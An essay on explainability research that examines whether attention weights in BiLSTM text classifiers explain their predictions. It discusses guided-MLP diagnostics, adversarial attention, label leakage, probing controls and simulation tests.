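The gain from using the base model's weights instead of the MLP's own is small on some datasets. It can be compared with sampling error, the variation expected from testing on one set of texts rather than another. For a classifier that is right on a share p of n texts, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.009 for p = 0.82 and the 1,725 test sentences of SST. F1 behaves much like accuracy on a balanced test set. For the unbalanced medical datasets, the estimates below use a similar approximation for F1 and assume that precision equals recall.

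| Dataset | Test texts | Gain of learned over uniform weights | Gain of base LSTM over learned weights | Rough standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1,614 | 0.295 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Anemia | 1,262 | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| SST | 1,725 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| IMDb | 4,356 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.005 |

The SST gain of 0.007 amounts to about a dozen sentences and is within the error of a single score. The Anemia gain isn't much more convincing. On IMDb and Diabetes, the gains are about three times the standard error of one score, so chance is a less likely explanation. These comparisons are rough because a difference between two scores has its own error. If the two classifiers' mistakes were independent, that error would be about 1.4 times that of one score. It is probably smaller, because they classified the same texts and probably made many of the same mistakes.

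The base model's weights did better on all four datasets, which would happen one time in 16 if the two sets of weights were equally good. That is suggestive, though hardly conclusive. The gain was also largest on Diabetes, where uniform weights had hurt the BiLSTM's performance the most, and smallest on SST, where they had hurt it the least.

Sampling error does not include variation between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter reported one score for each combination of dataset and set of guide weights, with no average or spread over repeated runs. They used eight random seeds for the base BiLSTM, and the script in their published code for running different seeds is for those baseline experiments, not the MLP.

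Their results for the trained adversaries give some idea of how much scores can vary. On SST, raising λ, which sets the reward for different attention, from 0.000525 to 0.000535 lowered the adversary's F1 from 0.823 to 0.814. On Diabetes, raising λ from 0 to 0.00001 lowered F1 from 0.779 to 0.769, although the average attention divergence stayed at 0.098. Changes this small in λ should hardly matter, so differences of about 0.01 may come from training alone. On IMDb, however, F1 stayed between 0.902 and 0.907 for every setting up to 0.001. An MLP may be more stable than these BiLSTM adversaries, but the pattern again supports the Diabetes and IMDb gains more than the other two.

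A proper repetition would retrain the BiLSTM as well as the MLP, because a different seed can produce different guide weights. Repeated runs are practical on these six datasets, since Tutek and Šnajder averaged the F1 scores of their own models over five runs on each.

### The adversary as a guide

The differences between the base model's weights and the adversary's are much larger. For this comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter used adversaries trained with λ = 0.001. Their attention differed more from the base model's than did that of the adversaries selected for the best F1 at a divergence above 0.4.

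| Dataset | Average JSD from base weights | Adversary's own F1 | F1 of MLP guided by adversary | F1 from always answering "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.503 | 0.33 |
| Anemia | 0.576 | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.78 |
| SST | 0.623 | 0.815 | 0.592 | 0.67 |
| IMDb | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.67 |

The clearest case is IMDb, where the adversary classified reviews as well as the base model did, but the MLP scored 0.905 with the base model's weights and only 0.700 with the adversary's. The adversary's LSTM can carry evidence to whatever position its attention layer emphasises, while the MLP needs the emphasised words to be informative in themselves.

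The Diabetes result is harder to interpret because the adversary was a worse classifier than the base model, with an F1 of 0.690 against 0.775. This may partly explain why its weights were a poor guide for the MLP. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not report the MLP's score with weights from the Diabetes adversary that matched the base model's F1.

On SST, the MLP with the adversary's weights had an F1 of 0.59, lower than if it had always predicted "positive". It could still have done better than guessing, because F1 on the positive class favors classifiers that predict "positive" often. A classifier with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.58 would have about the same F1 and be right on roughly 60% of the sentences.

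The MLP performed better with uniform weights than with the adversary's on both SST and IMDb. This is less surprising given that the adversary is trained to move weight away from the words the base model emphasises. If those words are informative, the adversary will tend to give them less than an equal share. The result is therefore good evidence that the base model emphasised informative words, but it doesn't establish that other attention weights are generally worse for the MLP. Weights from a BiLSTM trained with a different seed would have been a useful comparison, because that training doesn't reward differing from the base model.

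The test helps with a problem that Tutek and Šnajder raised after training their own adversaries. They found the results hard to interpret because, without knowing which words plausibly explain a text's class, nobody can tell whether a high divergence indicates an alternative explanation or an adversarial one. For instance, an adversary might move its attention from "terrible" to "awful" in a review that contains both. Its weights would diverge sharply from the base model's but should still work well in an MLP. The IMDb adversary's weights did not, so most of its changes were probably not swaps between similarly informative words.

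### The Anemia exception

On Anemia, the MLP scored 0.932 with the adversary's weights and 0.931 with the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this similarity to the data. Most Anemia cases are positive, and positive cases in medical datasets of this kind tend to contain a few indicative words, so the base model's helpful weights are hard for an adversary to replace. At the same λ, the adversary's weights therefore stayed closer to the base model's than on the other datasets, with an average JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61.

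The gap between 0.58 and 0.61 looks too small to matter, but a calculation suggests that it could, especially in long texts. Suppose the base model puts all its weight on five decisive words. The adversary leaves a share q of its own weight on those words, in the same proportions, and puts the rest elsewhere. The divergence is then

JSD = ½ [ln(2 / (1 + q)) + q ln(2q / (1 + q)) + (1 − q) ln 2]

The Anemia figure of 0.576 corresponds to a q of about 6%, and the IMDb figure of 0.615 to about 3.6%. If q is split evenly over five words, each of them gets about 26 times the weight it would have under uniform attention in an Anemia summary of 2,188 tokens, but only 1.3 times in an IMDb review of 179 tokens. The same calculation gives about seven times the uniform weight for Diabetes and far less than the uniform weight for SST.

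This matches three of the four results. The MLP did better with the adversary's weights than with uniform weights on both medical datasets, and worse on SST. It also did clearly worse on IMDb, perhaps because much of the remaining weight fell on a few misleading words. Text length may therefore partly explain the exception, alongside the indicative words that Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed to.

Their explanation could be tested with adversaries they had already trained. At λ = 0.01, the Anemia adversary's average divergence was 0.693, practically the maximum, and its own F1 had fallen to 0.872. If the explanation is right, the MLP should perform much worse with those weights.

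### What Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded

Wiegreffe and Pinter took the usefulness of the base model's weights as evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary. They argued that the weights "encode some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". The experiment supports the claim about token importance better than the claim about model independence, because it transferred weights from only one kind of model to one other kind, trained on the same texts and classes. In their talk, they recommended guides for a narrower purpose, judging "token-output correlation".

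Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded from the adversary's failures that attention in these recurrent networks learns "something meaningful about the relationship between tokens and prediction" that an adversary cannot easily "hack". This is consistent with their concession that attention scores are easily manipulable. An adversary can easily change the weights while keeping its own predictions, but on SST and IMDb it could not also keep the weights useful to a classifier without context.

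They also described adversarial weights as "usually completely incapable" of guiding such a classifier. That is too strong for the Diabetes dataset, where the adversary's weights raised the MLP's F1 by about 0.10 over uniform weights. Their broader claim was only that the earlier experiments had not disproved that attention can be useful for explanation.

### The search for replications

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the guided MLP on other datasets, in other languages or with a Transformer's attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter released their code and named other tasks and languages as future work, but the direct evidence is still their 16 scores on four English datasets.

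Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, described the test but replicated Jain and Wallace's correlation experiment instead. They used only SST and IMDb, partly because they could not get access to the medical records. Their results still bear on whether attention weights identify informative words. They replaced the softmax with sparsemax, which can give words a weight of exactly zero, and compared attention with gradients only over the words with nonzero weights. With additive attention, the average rank correlation was between 0.72 and 0.83, far higher than for the full ranking, although it varied widely between texts. With dot-product attention on SST, it was only 0.26 for negative sentences and 0.03 for positive ones. The agreement therefore depends on how the model computes its attention scores, and Wiegreffe and Pinter ran the guided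 MLP only with weights from additive attention.

*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) reused Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary and four of their six datasets, again without the guided MLP. It split the attention weights into a part that affects the attention output and a part that cancels out, and kept only the first, called efficient attention. It argued that the base model's weights and the adversary's have nearly the same efficient attention when the two models' predictions are close. If so, much of the difference between the two sets of weights would not change a BiLSTM's output, even though it greatly affects an MLP's, because the MLP averages different vectors.

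Their argument also relies on a proof that efficient attention is never negative and so can still be read as a set of shares, but this claim does not hold in general. Suppose three hidden states are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, with attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Their method turns these weights into 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15, which still sum to 1 and give the same attention output of 0.03. Naim and Asher expected their results to carry over to modern Transformers but did not test any.

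The closest Transformer counterpart to the guided MLP is a translation experiment. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) trained student models to translate German, French and Arabic into English. They gave the students maps from an already trained teacher model, showing how much each source word mattered to each translated word. They compared eight kinds of map, including the teacher's attention weights averaged over layers and heads.

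With Marian-MT as the teacher, attention was among the three most helpful kinds of map in all three language pairs. The best maps raised the BLEU score by up to 20.0 points for German, 28.8 for French and 27.9 for Arabic. Results were less consistent with mBART, a larger multilingual teacher. Its attention maps raised BLEU by up to 32.6 points for French but lowered it for German in three of the four ways of combining them with the student's own attention scores.

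Like the 2019 result, these experiments show that one model's attention can help another perform a task, but they differ in two ways. First, the student is itself a Transformer and sees every word in context, so its score doesn't show whether the emphasised words are informative on their own. Second, Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the source text together with its correct translation or, in some experiments, the teacher's translation, and supplied them during testing as well as training. A map could therefore give the student information about the translation it had to produce. The researchers called this an oracle setting and used the scores only to compare kinds of map.

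## Does the diagnostic result show what the model relied on?

Anyone who takes the guided MLP's scores as evidence that an attention heatmap explains the BiLSTM's predictions needs an argument like this:

1. The base model's attention weights help a context-free classifier.
2. They help because they mark words that are informative about the correct class.
3. The words that are informative about the class are the words the base model relied on.
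4. Therefore, the attention weights explain the base model's predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter did not set out the argument in this form, and their own claim was weaker than its conclusion. The MLP's scores directly support only the first premise, and the support is weak on SST. The other two premises need separate evidence, because either could be false even if the MLP scored well.

### How attention weights can leak the answer

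The second premise is false if the weights help the MLP through label leakage, where the pattern of weights encodes the BiLSTM's prediction even though the words with high weights are uninformative.

Suppose the BiLSTM puts most of its attention on "the" in positive reviews and on "film" in negative ones. An MLP trained with these weights can learn a high score for "the" and a low score for "film". The table applies such scores to "the film was brilliant" and "the film was dull".

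| | the | film | was | brilliant / dull | Weighted sum | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word score | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Weights for "the film was brilliant" | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.64 | 0.93 |
| Weights for "the film was dull" | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −2.64 | 0.07 |

The MLP classifies both reviews correctly without using "brilliant" or "dull". Its F1 would be excellent, and the heatmaps would be worthless.

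Researchers who test explanations of image classifiers face the same problem. One common test blanks out the pixels that an explanation marks as important, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed how much information an altered image x′ gives the new classifier about the class C. With M standing for the mask, the pattern of blanked pixels, they showed that

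I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The vertical bar means "given". The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, the second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the part of the mask's information that the altered image doesn't reveal. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image, a good explanation marks pixels on the object's side, so the new classifier can get the answer from the location of the blank area.

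The same equation holds if M is a set of attention weights. In the example with "the" and "film", the weights alone determine the class, so all of the MLP's information about the class comes from the second term. In practice, the guided MLP probably can't recover all the information in the weights, because it reduces the text to one averaged vector.

The choice of features can itself carry information about the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined L2X, a method that trains one network to select a few features of an input and another to classify the input from those features alone. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96% accuracy using a single pixel from each image. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the selecting network had already classified the digit and encoded the result in its choice of pixel.

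### Attention to meaningless tokens

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage in attention weights with an experiment on IMDb reviews. The attention layer could use the whole review to compute its weights, but it could place weight on only nine tokens. Five were the first tokens of the review, and the other four were "A", "B", "C" and "D", which were added to every review. The added tokens contain no information about the film, so an attention layer that marked informative words would give them almost no weight.

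One version of the model added up the weighted word embeddings (pooling). Another processed them with a recurrent convolutional network (RCNN), which is sensitive to word order. Bai and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed so that training could not store information about the class in them. The table gives the share of attention on the four added tokens, averaged over ten runs, and includes the results of two remedies.

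| Model | Training | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Ordinary | 68.3% | 93.5% |
| Pooling | Random attention pretraining | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| Pooling | Instance weighting | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| RCNN | Ordinary | 17.0% | 85.2% |
| RCNN | Random attention pretraining | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| RCNN | Instance weighting | 20.5% | 20.8% |

With ordinary training, the pooling model put 68.0% of its attention on "A" in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones. In negative reviews, it divided most of its attention among "B", "C" and "D". The rest of the model could therefore classify a review by which tokens received most of the attention. Bai and colleagues suggest that this pattern appeared in every run because the fixed embedding of "A" happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while those of the other three are slightly closer to "bad".

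Both remedies are meant to stop the layers after attention from learning such a code. In random attention pretraining, Bai and colleagues first trained those layers with random attention weights, which can't reveal the class. They then froze those layers and trained only the attention layer, which had to find words that the frozen layers could already use.

Instance weighting changes how much each text counts during training. A text with class y and attention pattern m counts

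w = P(y) / P(y | m)

times, where a separate classifier estimates P(y | m), the probability of the class given the attention pattern alone. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of those with most of their attention on "A" are positive. A positive review with this pattern then counts 0.5/0.9, or 0.56 times, and a negative one counts 0.5/0.1, or five times. After this correction, the pattern no longer predicts the class.

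The remedies reduced attention to the added tokens in most cases. Instance weighting slightly increased it for positive reviews in the RCNN, from 17.0% to 20.5%, but the total share and its division among the four tokens were then almost the same for both classes. The attention pattern therefore revealed much less about the answer. After random pretraining, the pooling model still gave "C" 20.2% of its attention in negative reviews and 2.3% in positive ones, so attention could still have leaked some information about the answer.

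Bai and colleagues also tested the remedies on L2X, using it to select words that explain another classifier's predictions. They measured how often that classifier reached its original prediction from the selected words alone. With ten words per IMDb review, ordinary L2X scored 89.2%. When they also gave the selecting network the original prediction, the score fell to 48.8%, about the same as guessing. The network could now pass on the prediction through its choice of words, and it often chose uninformative ones such as "and". Random pretraining raised the score to 97.1% and instance weighting to 94.3%. But random pretraining lowered the score from 94.9% to 66.3% on handwritten digits, and instance weighting did slightly worse than ordinary L2X on Yelp reviews.

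### Does the guided MLP have the same problem?

Like the guided MLP, Bai and colleagues' pooling model averages word vectors that contain no context, using weights computed from the whole text. But two features of their experiment made leakage more likely.

First, they trained the attention layer together with the layers that used its weights, so the attention layer could learn to encode the class in the weights and the other layers could learn to decode it. But training the guided MLP does not change its guide weights. The BiLSTM that produced those weights had its own output layer, which received hidden states already rich in context, so encoding the class in the weights would have done little to improve its predictions.

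Second, with the limit of nine tokens, the rest of the review could influence the answer only through the attention weights, and the first five words of a review are rarely enough to tell whether it is positive. In an ordinary BiLSTM, information can also move through the hidden states.

Leakage could still occur by accident, because the MLP will use any correlation between the weights and the class. Mohankumar and colleagues found that ordinary LSTMs can give punctuation a lot of attention on Yelp reviews. If a model gave more weight to full stops in negative reviews than in positive ones, an MLP could learn to treat heavily weighted full stops as a sign of a negative review. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not test for this.

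Leakage is harder to notice when the highlighted words are informative. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "bad", and the BiLSTM correctly classifies the whole review as positive and puts most of its attention on "great". The MLP will then classify the review correctly too. The heatmap is convincing, but the MLP succeeded because the BiLSTM had already weighed the two words against each other.

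The MLP that learns its own attention weights can't benefit in this way, because it scores each word without context. Its large improvement over uniform weights on Diabetes therefore shows that emphasising informative words can help a great deal. The additional improvement from the base model's weights may come from a better choice of words, from useful context or from leakage. The second premise is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

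### Informative words may not be the words the model used

Even if the weights mark informative words, the base model may have relied on different words. Suppose nearly every discharge summary that mentions "insulin" also mentions "glucose". The BiLSTM could recognise diabetes from "glucose", carry that information to the hidden state at "insulin", and put its attention there. The MLP would do well with most of the weight on "insulin", because the word is a good sign of diabetes. Yet deleting "insulin" might not change the BiLSTM's prediction.

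The guided MLP can't detect this, because the test uses only the base model's attention weights. The MLP is trained on the correct classes, and its F1 score measures agreement with those classes rather than with the base model's predictions. Agreement between two accurate classifiers is also weak evidence that they use the same words. If each is right on 90% of a two-class test set, they must agree on at least 80% of it, however different their methods are.

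A model can also rely on a word to decide where to put its attention without giving that word much weight. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, doctors use the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, to decide whether a patient with chest pain needs heart imaging or a chest X-ray. A selecting network could use the troponin level to choose which scan to highlight, yet leave troponin out of the explanation. Similarly, a BiLSTM might read "mother" in "mother had diabetes" and lower the weight on "diabetes". "Mother" would then affect the prediction but barely show in the heatmap.

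### Control tasks

Researchers who use ordinary probes also need to distinguish what a probe has learned from what the original model contains or uses. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the first part of this problem. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every context, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The probe could succeed by memorising each word's tag.

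Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP identified parts of speech almost perfectly, but it learned meaningless tags nearly as well. Its high accuracy was therefore weak evidence that ELMo's hidden states were organised by part of speech. Reducing the MLP to ten hidden units made memorising harder and barely lowered its accuracy on parts of speech. Layers could also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second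 (31.4).

The guided MLP also learns a lot by itself, including which words tend to appear in positive and negative reviews. The MLP with uniform weights shows how much an MLP can learn without a guide, so it serves a similar purpose to a control task. But it doesn't show why a better guide helps.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that hidden states contain no information about random tags, so a probe that predicts the tags must have learned them itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this assumption after its own probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That small gap made the probe look unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A hidden state that identifies its word makes any fixed assignment of tags to words easier to learn, so high control accuracy may partly reflect the hidden states. *Understanding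 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy.

High selectivity is evidence that hidden states contain a property, but not that the model uses it.

### Removing information to see whether a model uses it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's hidden states and measuring how much worse the model performed its main task. They studied BERT, a Transformer trained to predict words, and began with its final layer.

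Their removal method trains a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, and then deletes from every hidden state the directions that the probe used. It trains another probe on what remains, deletes its directions too, and repeats this until a linear probe does little better than always guessing the most common label. The altered hidden states then go to BERT's word-prediction layer.

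Deleting many directions could damage the predictions regardless of what information those directions held, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, which was easy because the words were visible in its input.

| Property removed | Accuracy of a probe for it | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random deletion |
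|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about basic parts of speech damaged the model's predictions far more than random deletion did. But removing information about where phrases start and end did no damage, although a probe could identify both with more than 80% accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues concluded that successfully probing for a property does not establish that the model uses it.

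The evidence is weaker for some properties than for others. Removing grammatical relations took 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random was almost as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT's input, both deletions lowered accuracy to 4.67%. They also gave the correct property back to the model and retrained its final layer. This restored accuracy for basic parts of speech but not fully for grammatical relations, so the method had probably removed other information as well.

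*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, with the original removal method, deleting random directions did more damage in two of three cases than deleting the directions linked to the property. Two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE, did not have this problem. The phrase-boundary result is also limited, because Elazar and colleagues removed only information that a linear probe could find, and BERT might have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

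These problems affect conclusions about which properties BERT uses, but not the distinction between a property being present and being used. Like a successful probe, a good F1 score for the guided MLP indicates that the weights contain useful information about the task. To find out whether the BiLSTM relied on the highlighted words, researchers would have to change those words, or the information about them, and run the BiLSTM again.

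### What the adversary's failure supports

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other main evidence was that a trained adversary's weights were usually much worse guides than the base model's. Their method of training the adversary made this result likely if the base model's weights mark informative words.

Rewarding a high KL divergence pushes the adversary to put weight on the words that the base model weighted least. Suppose the adversary gives a word a weight of 0.9. That word contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05), or 2.6, to the divergence if the base model gave it 0.05, but 6.1 if the base model gave it 0.001. If the base model gave more weight to informative words, the words it weighted least will mostly be uninformative.

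This explanation requires the base model's attention weights to mark informative words, so the adversary's failure supports the second premise. The failure gives little support to the third premise, because the explanation could be true even if the base model didn't rely on those words.

The IMDb adversary also shows how the third premise can fail. It must have used informative words to classify reviews as well as it did, but its attention weights did not reliably indicate which words those were. The base model might also have relied on some words that it gave little weight.

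### The case against arbitrary weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter could reply that their case needs only the first premise, because they used the guided MLP's results to dispute the claim that attention weights are arbitrary. Arbitrary weights should not help an MLP more than uniform ones. Weights that leaked the answer would still be regularly connected with the class, so they would not be arbitrary.

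This is a good defence of what the experiment established. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) interpreted the result similarly in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They thought it weakened the claim that attention is not explanation without suggesting that attention is explanation.

However, Wiegreffe and Pinter also wrote that the ultimate question was whether high weights on parts of the input lead a model to its prediction. Showing that weights are not arbitrary does not answer that question. A doctor looking at a heatmap of a discharge summary wants to know whether the model predicted diabetes because of the highlighted words, and useful weights are compatible with either answer.

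### Do high weights mark hidden states that share information with the prediction?

Wen and colleagues came closer to the base model's own behaviour by comparing its hidden states with its predictions instead of the correct classes. They ranked the hidden states in each test text by attention weight, grouped the states of the same rank across texts, and estimated the mutual information between each group and the model's output. For this estimate, they sorted the hidden states into 50 to 200 clusters and the outputs of two-class models into five.

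They used Kendall's τ, with more importance given to the highest attention weights, to check whether mutual information with the output increased with attention rank. The average τ was 0.92 for BiLSTMs with additive attention. Across three kinds of encoder, it was 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention.

An LSTM could produce this agreement by moving information to whichever positions receive attention. To test this, Wen and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained the rest of the model from scratch. The correlation fell by 1.23 on Diabetes, 0.97 on Anemia and 0.71 on SST, but by only 0.16 on IMDb. When they instead froze the hidden states and retrained the attention layer, the correlation stayed about the same or rose slightly. They concluded that additive attention learns to find the hidden states that are most informative about the output. The small fall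 on IMDb suggests that the LSTM may have contributed there by moving information to the positions with high attention weights.

Wen and colleagues repeated the test with trained adversaries, and τ fell by no more than 0.09. The adversaries' high weights therefore also marked hidden states that were informative about the adversaries' own predictions. This is compatible with the guided MLP usually doing badly with adversarial weights, because the MLP uses only the words at the highlighted positions. A hidden state at "was" can share a lot of information with the prediction even if the word "was" shares none. The comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues' adversaries differed less from their base models than the adversaries that guided the MLP did.

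The results therefore support heatmaps of hidden states better than heatmaps of words. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis did not connect the words to the output. Their measure describes average patterns over a test set, so it can't show whether the highest weight marked the most important hidden state in a particular review. They also found that the ranking was less reliable when attention weights were close together, so small differences in heatmap colour may mean nothing.

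### Controls that would strengthen the diagnostic

Further experiments could separate the possible reasons for the guided MLP's success. To test for leakage, a researcher could average the weight the base model gives each word across all the training texts, rescale these averages to sum to 1 in each text, and use them as guide weights. The word "great" would then have the same weight relative to "bad" in every review that contains both, so the weights could not contain information about the base model's judgement of a particular review. If the MLP kept its advantage, that would be strong evidence that the base model's weights mark informative words. If it lost the advantage, the original weights could have helped either by leaking the model's judgement or by reflecting useful context.

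Jethani and colleagues designed a different control, an evaluator called EVAL-X. They train it on inputs with randomly hidden features, so it can't learn a connection between the pattern of hidden features and the class. *Don't be fooled* (2023) also favours this approach over training a new evaluator for each explanation method, which can give high scores to explanations that encode the answer. For the guided MLP, this would mean training it with random attention weights and using the base model's weights only during testing. The MLP could not then learn a code like the one involving "the" and "film". It would still benefit if the BiLSTM chose between "great" and "bad" based on its own answer, so this control works best alongside the word averages.

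Researchers also need to control for position, because the end of a review may be more informative than the beginning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared its probes with control probes that could succeed only by recognising a hidden state's position, and with others trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. For the guided MLP, a researcher could similarly replace each weight with the average weight at that relative position in a text, whatever word appears there. If the averages helped as much as the original weights, the advantage would have come from position rather than from marking particular words.

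Alternatively, the weights may simply favour content words over punctuation and words such as "the". To check this, a researcher could give the same sentiment weights to an MLP that predicts something else about the reviews, such as whether each film is a comedy. Weights that specifically mark sentiment should help much less with this task.

None of these controls tests what the base model relied on. A researcher could test this by applying leave-one-out to the base model, comparing the effect of deleting a highlighted word with that of deleting a word that is equally informative to the MLP but received little attention. If deleting the highlighted words consistently changed the base model's predictions more, the weights would identify words the model relied on, not just words that are informative about the class.

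## Tests that ask a second model to predict the first from its attention

The guided MLP learns the correct class of each text, so its score measures how useful the attention weights are for the task. Other researchers instead train a second model to reproduce the base model's predictions, including the wrong ones. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because an explanation scores well only if it helps the second model predict what the base model does. It also avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by correct answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes success at this kind of prediction as a special case of faithfulness, in which the predictor is a person or a language model.

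Predicting the base model's output instead of the correct class makes a difference only for texts that the base model gets wrong. If a sentiment classifier is right on 93.5% of reviews, a second model that always gave the correct class would match it on 93.5% of them without any information about how it works. High agreement therefore means little by itself, and researchers need to compare it with the agreement of a second model given no explanations or random ones.

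### Passing on a few words

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treated explanation as communication. An explainer selects a few words from a text, and a second classifier, which they call the layperson, predicts the base model's output from those words. They measured how often the two classifiers agreed on the test texts.

The base models were recurrent networks with attention, similar to those in the 2019 dispute. The layperson was a linear model that ignores word order. Treviso and Martins kept it simple because a more powerful model might succeed even with bad explanations. The layperson received five words per text on SST and ten on IMDb, AG News and Yelp. On SNLI, it received the whole hypothesis and four words of the premise.

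The attention explainers selected the words with the highest weights. Besides softmax, Treviso and Martins tried sparsemax and the related 1.5-entmax, which tends to give more words nonzero weights than sparsemax does. Their gradient explainer multiplied each word's gradient by its embedding, as Jain and Wallace had done.

| How the explainer selected words | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
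| At random | 69.4% | 67.3% | 92.4% | 58.3% | 75.8% |
| Gradient | 79.4% | 86.3% | 96.5% | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Erasure | 80.1% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Softmax attention | 84.2% | 93.1% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| 1.5-entmax attention | 85.2% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Sparsemax attention | 85.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

The 1.5-entmax and sparsemax rows are for separately trained classifiers, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Among the explainers for the softmax classifier, attention did best on every dataset. It beat the gradient by 5 to 10 points on SST, IMDb and Yelp, but by only 1 or 2 on the other two. Its lead over erasure is less informative, because the erasure explainer also relied on attention. It repeatedly picked the word with the highest attention weight, blanked out that word's embedding and reran the classifier.

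Treviso and Martins suggested that the words with the largest local effect on the output are not necessarily the most informative. This is especially likely here because the layperson is a model that ignores word order. In "not good", the word "not" may have a large gradient but is of little use to the layperson, so a faithful explainer would score lower for selecting it. Like the guided MLP, this test favours words that are informative on their own.

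The selected words can also leak the BiLSTM's prediction, as when it puts its attention on "great" in a review that also contains "bad". The layperson's accuracy on the correct classes is weak evidence of this. With the ten words that softmax attention selected, the layperson classified 89.5% of IMDb reviews correctly, compared with 89.0% for the same kind of model with every word. Attention may have removed distracting words, or its choice of words may have passed on the BiLSTM's own judgement.

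To limit leakage when they trained an explainer and a layperson together, Treviso and Martins barred the explainer from selecting very common words such as "the" and increasingly hid the base model's prediction from it during training. On IMDb, people who saw the trained explainer's words, fewer than three on average, matched the base model on 96.8% of the sampled reviews. They matched it on 89.3% with five words from softmax attention and on 73.5% with five from the gradient. On SNLI, however, the machine layperson matched the base model 93.5% of the time using the trained explainer's words, while people matched it only 58.0% of the time. Treviso and Martins concluded that SNLI needs more sophisticated explainers. One would also expect such a wide gap if the two models had developed a code that people couldn't read.

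### Explanations during training only

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) prevented this kind of leakage. They called the base model the teacher and the second model the student. The student learned from texts and the teacher's predictions and explanations for them, but during testing it received only new texts.

This works because the student already has the teacher's prediction for every training text, so an explanation that merely encodes the prediction adds nothing, and the student gets no explanations during testing. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues included a deliberately worthless explanation, which marked the first 10% of the tokens in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. They wrote that it would get a perfect score in Treviso and Martins's game. That isn't quite right for a layperson that ignores word order, but a code that selected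 a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones would get a perfect score.

The teacher was a BERT classifier with 93.5% accuracy on IMDb. Each explanation marked the 10% of tokens that a method ranked highest, and the students used the marks in one of two ways:

- In attention regularisation, the student's loss includes a penalty, KL(α_exp ‖ α_student), for attention that differs from an even spread over the marked tokens.
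- In multitask learning, the student has to predict which tokens carry marks as well as what the teacher's prediction is.

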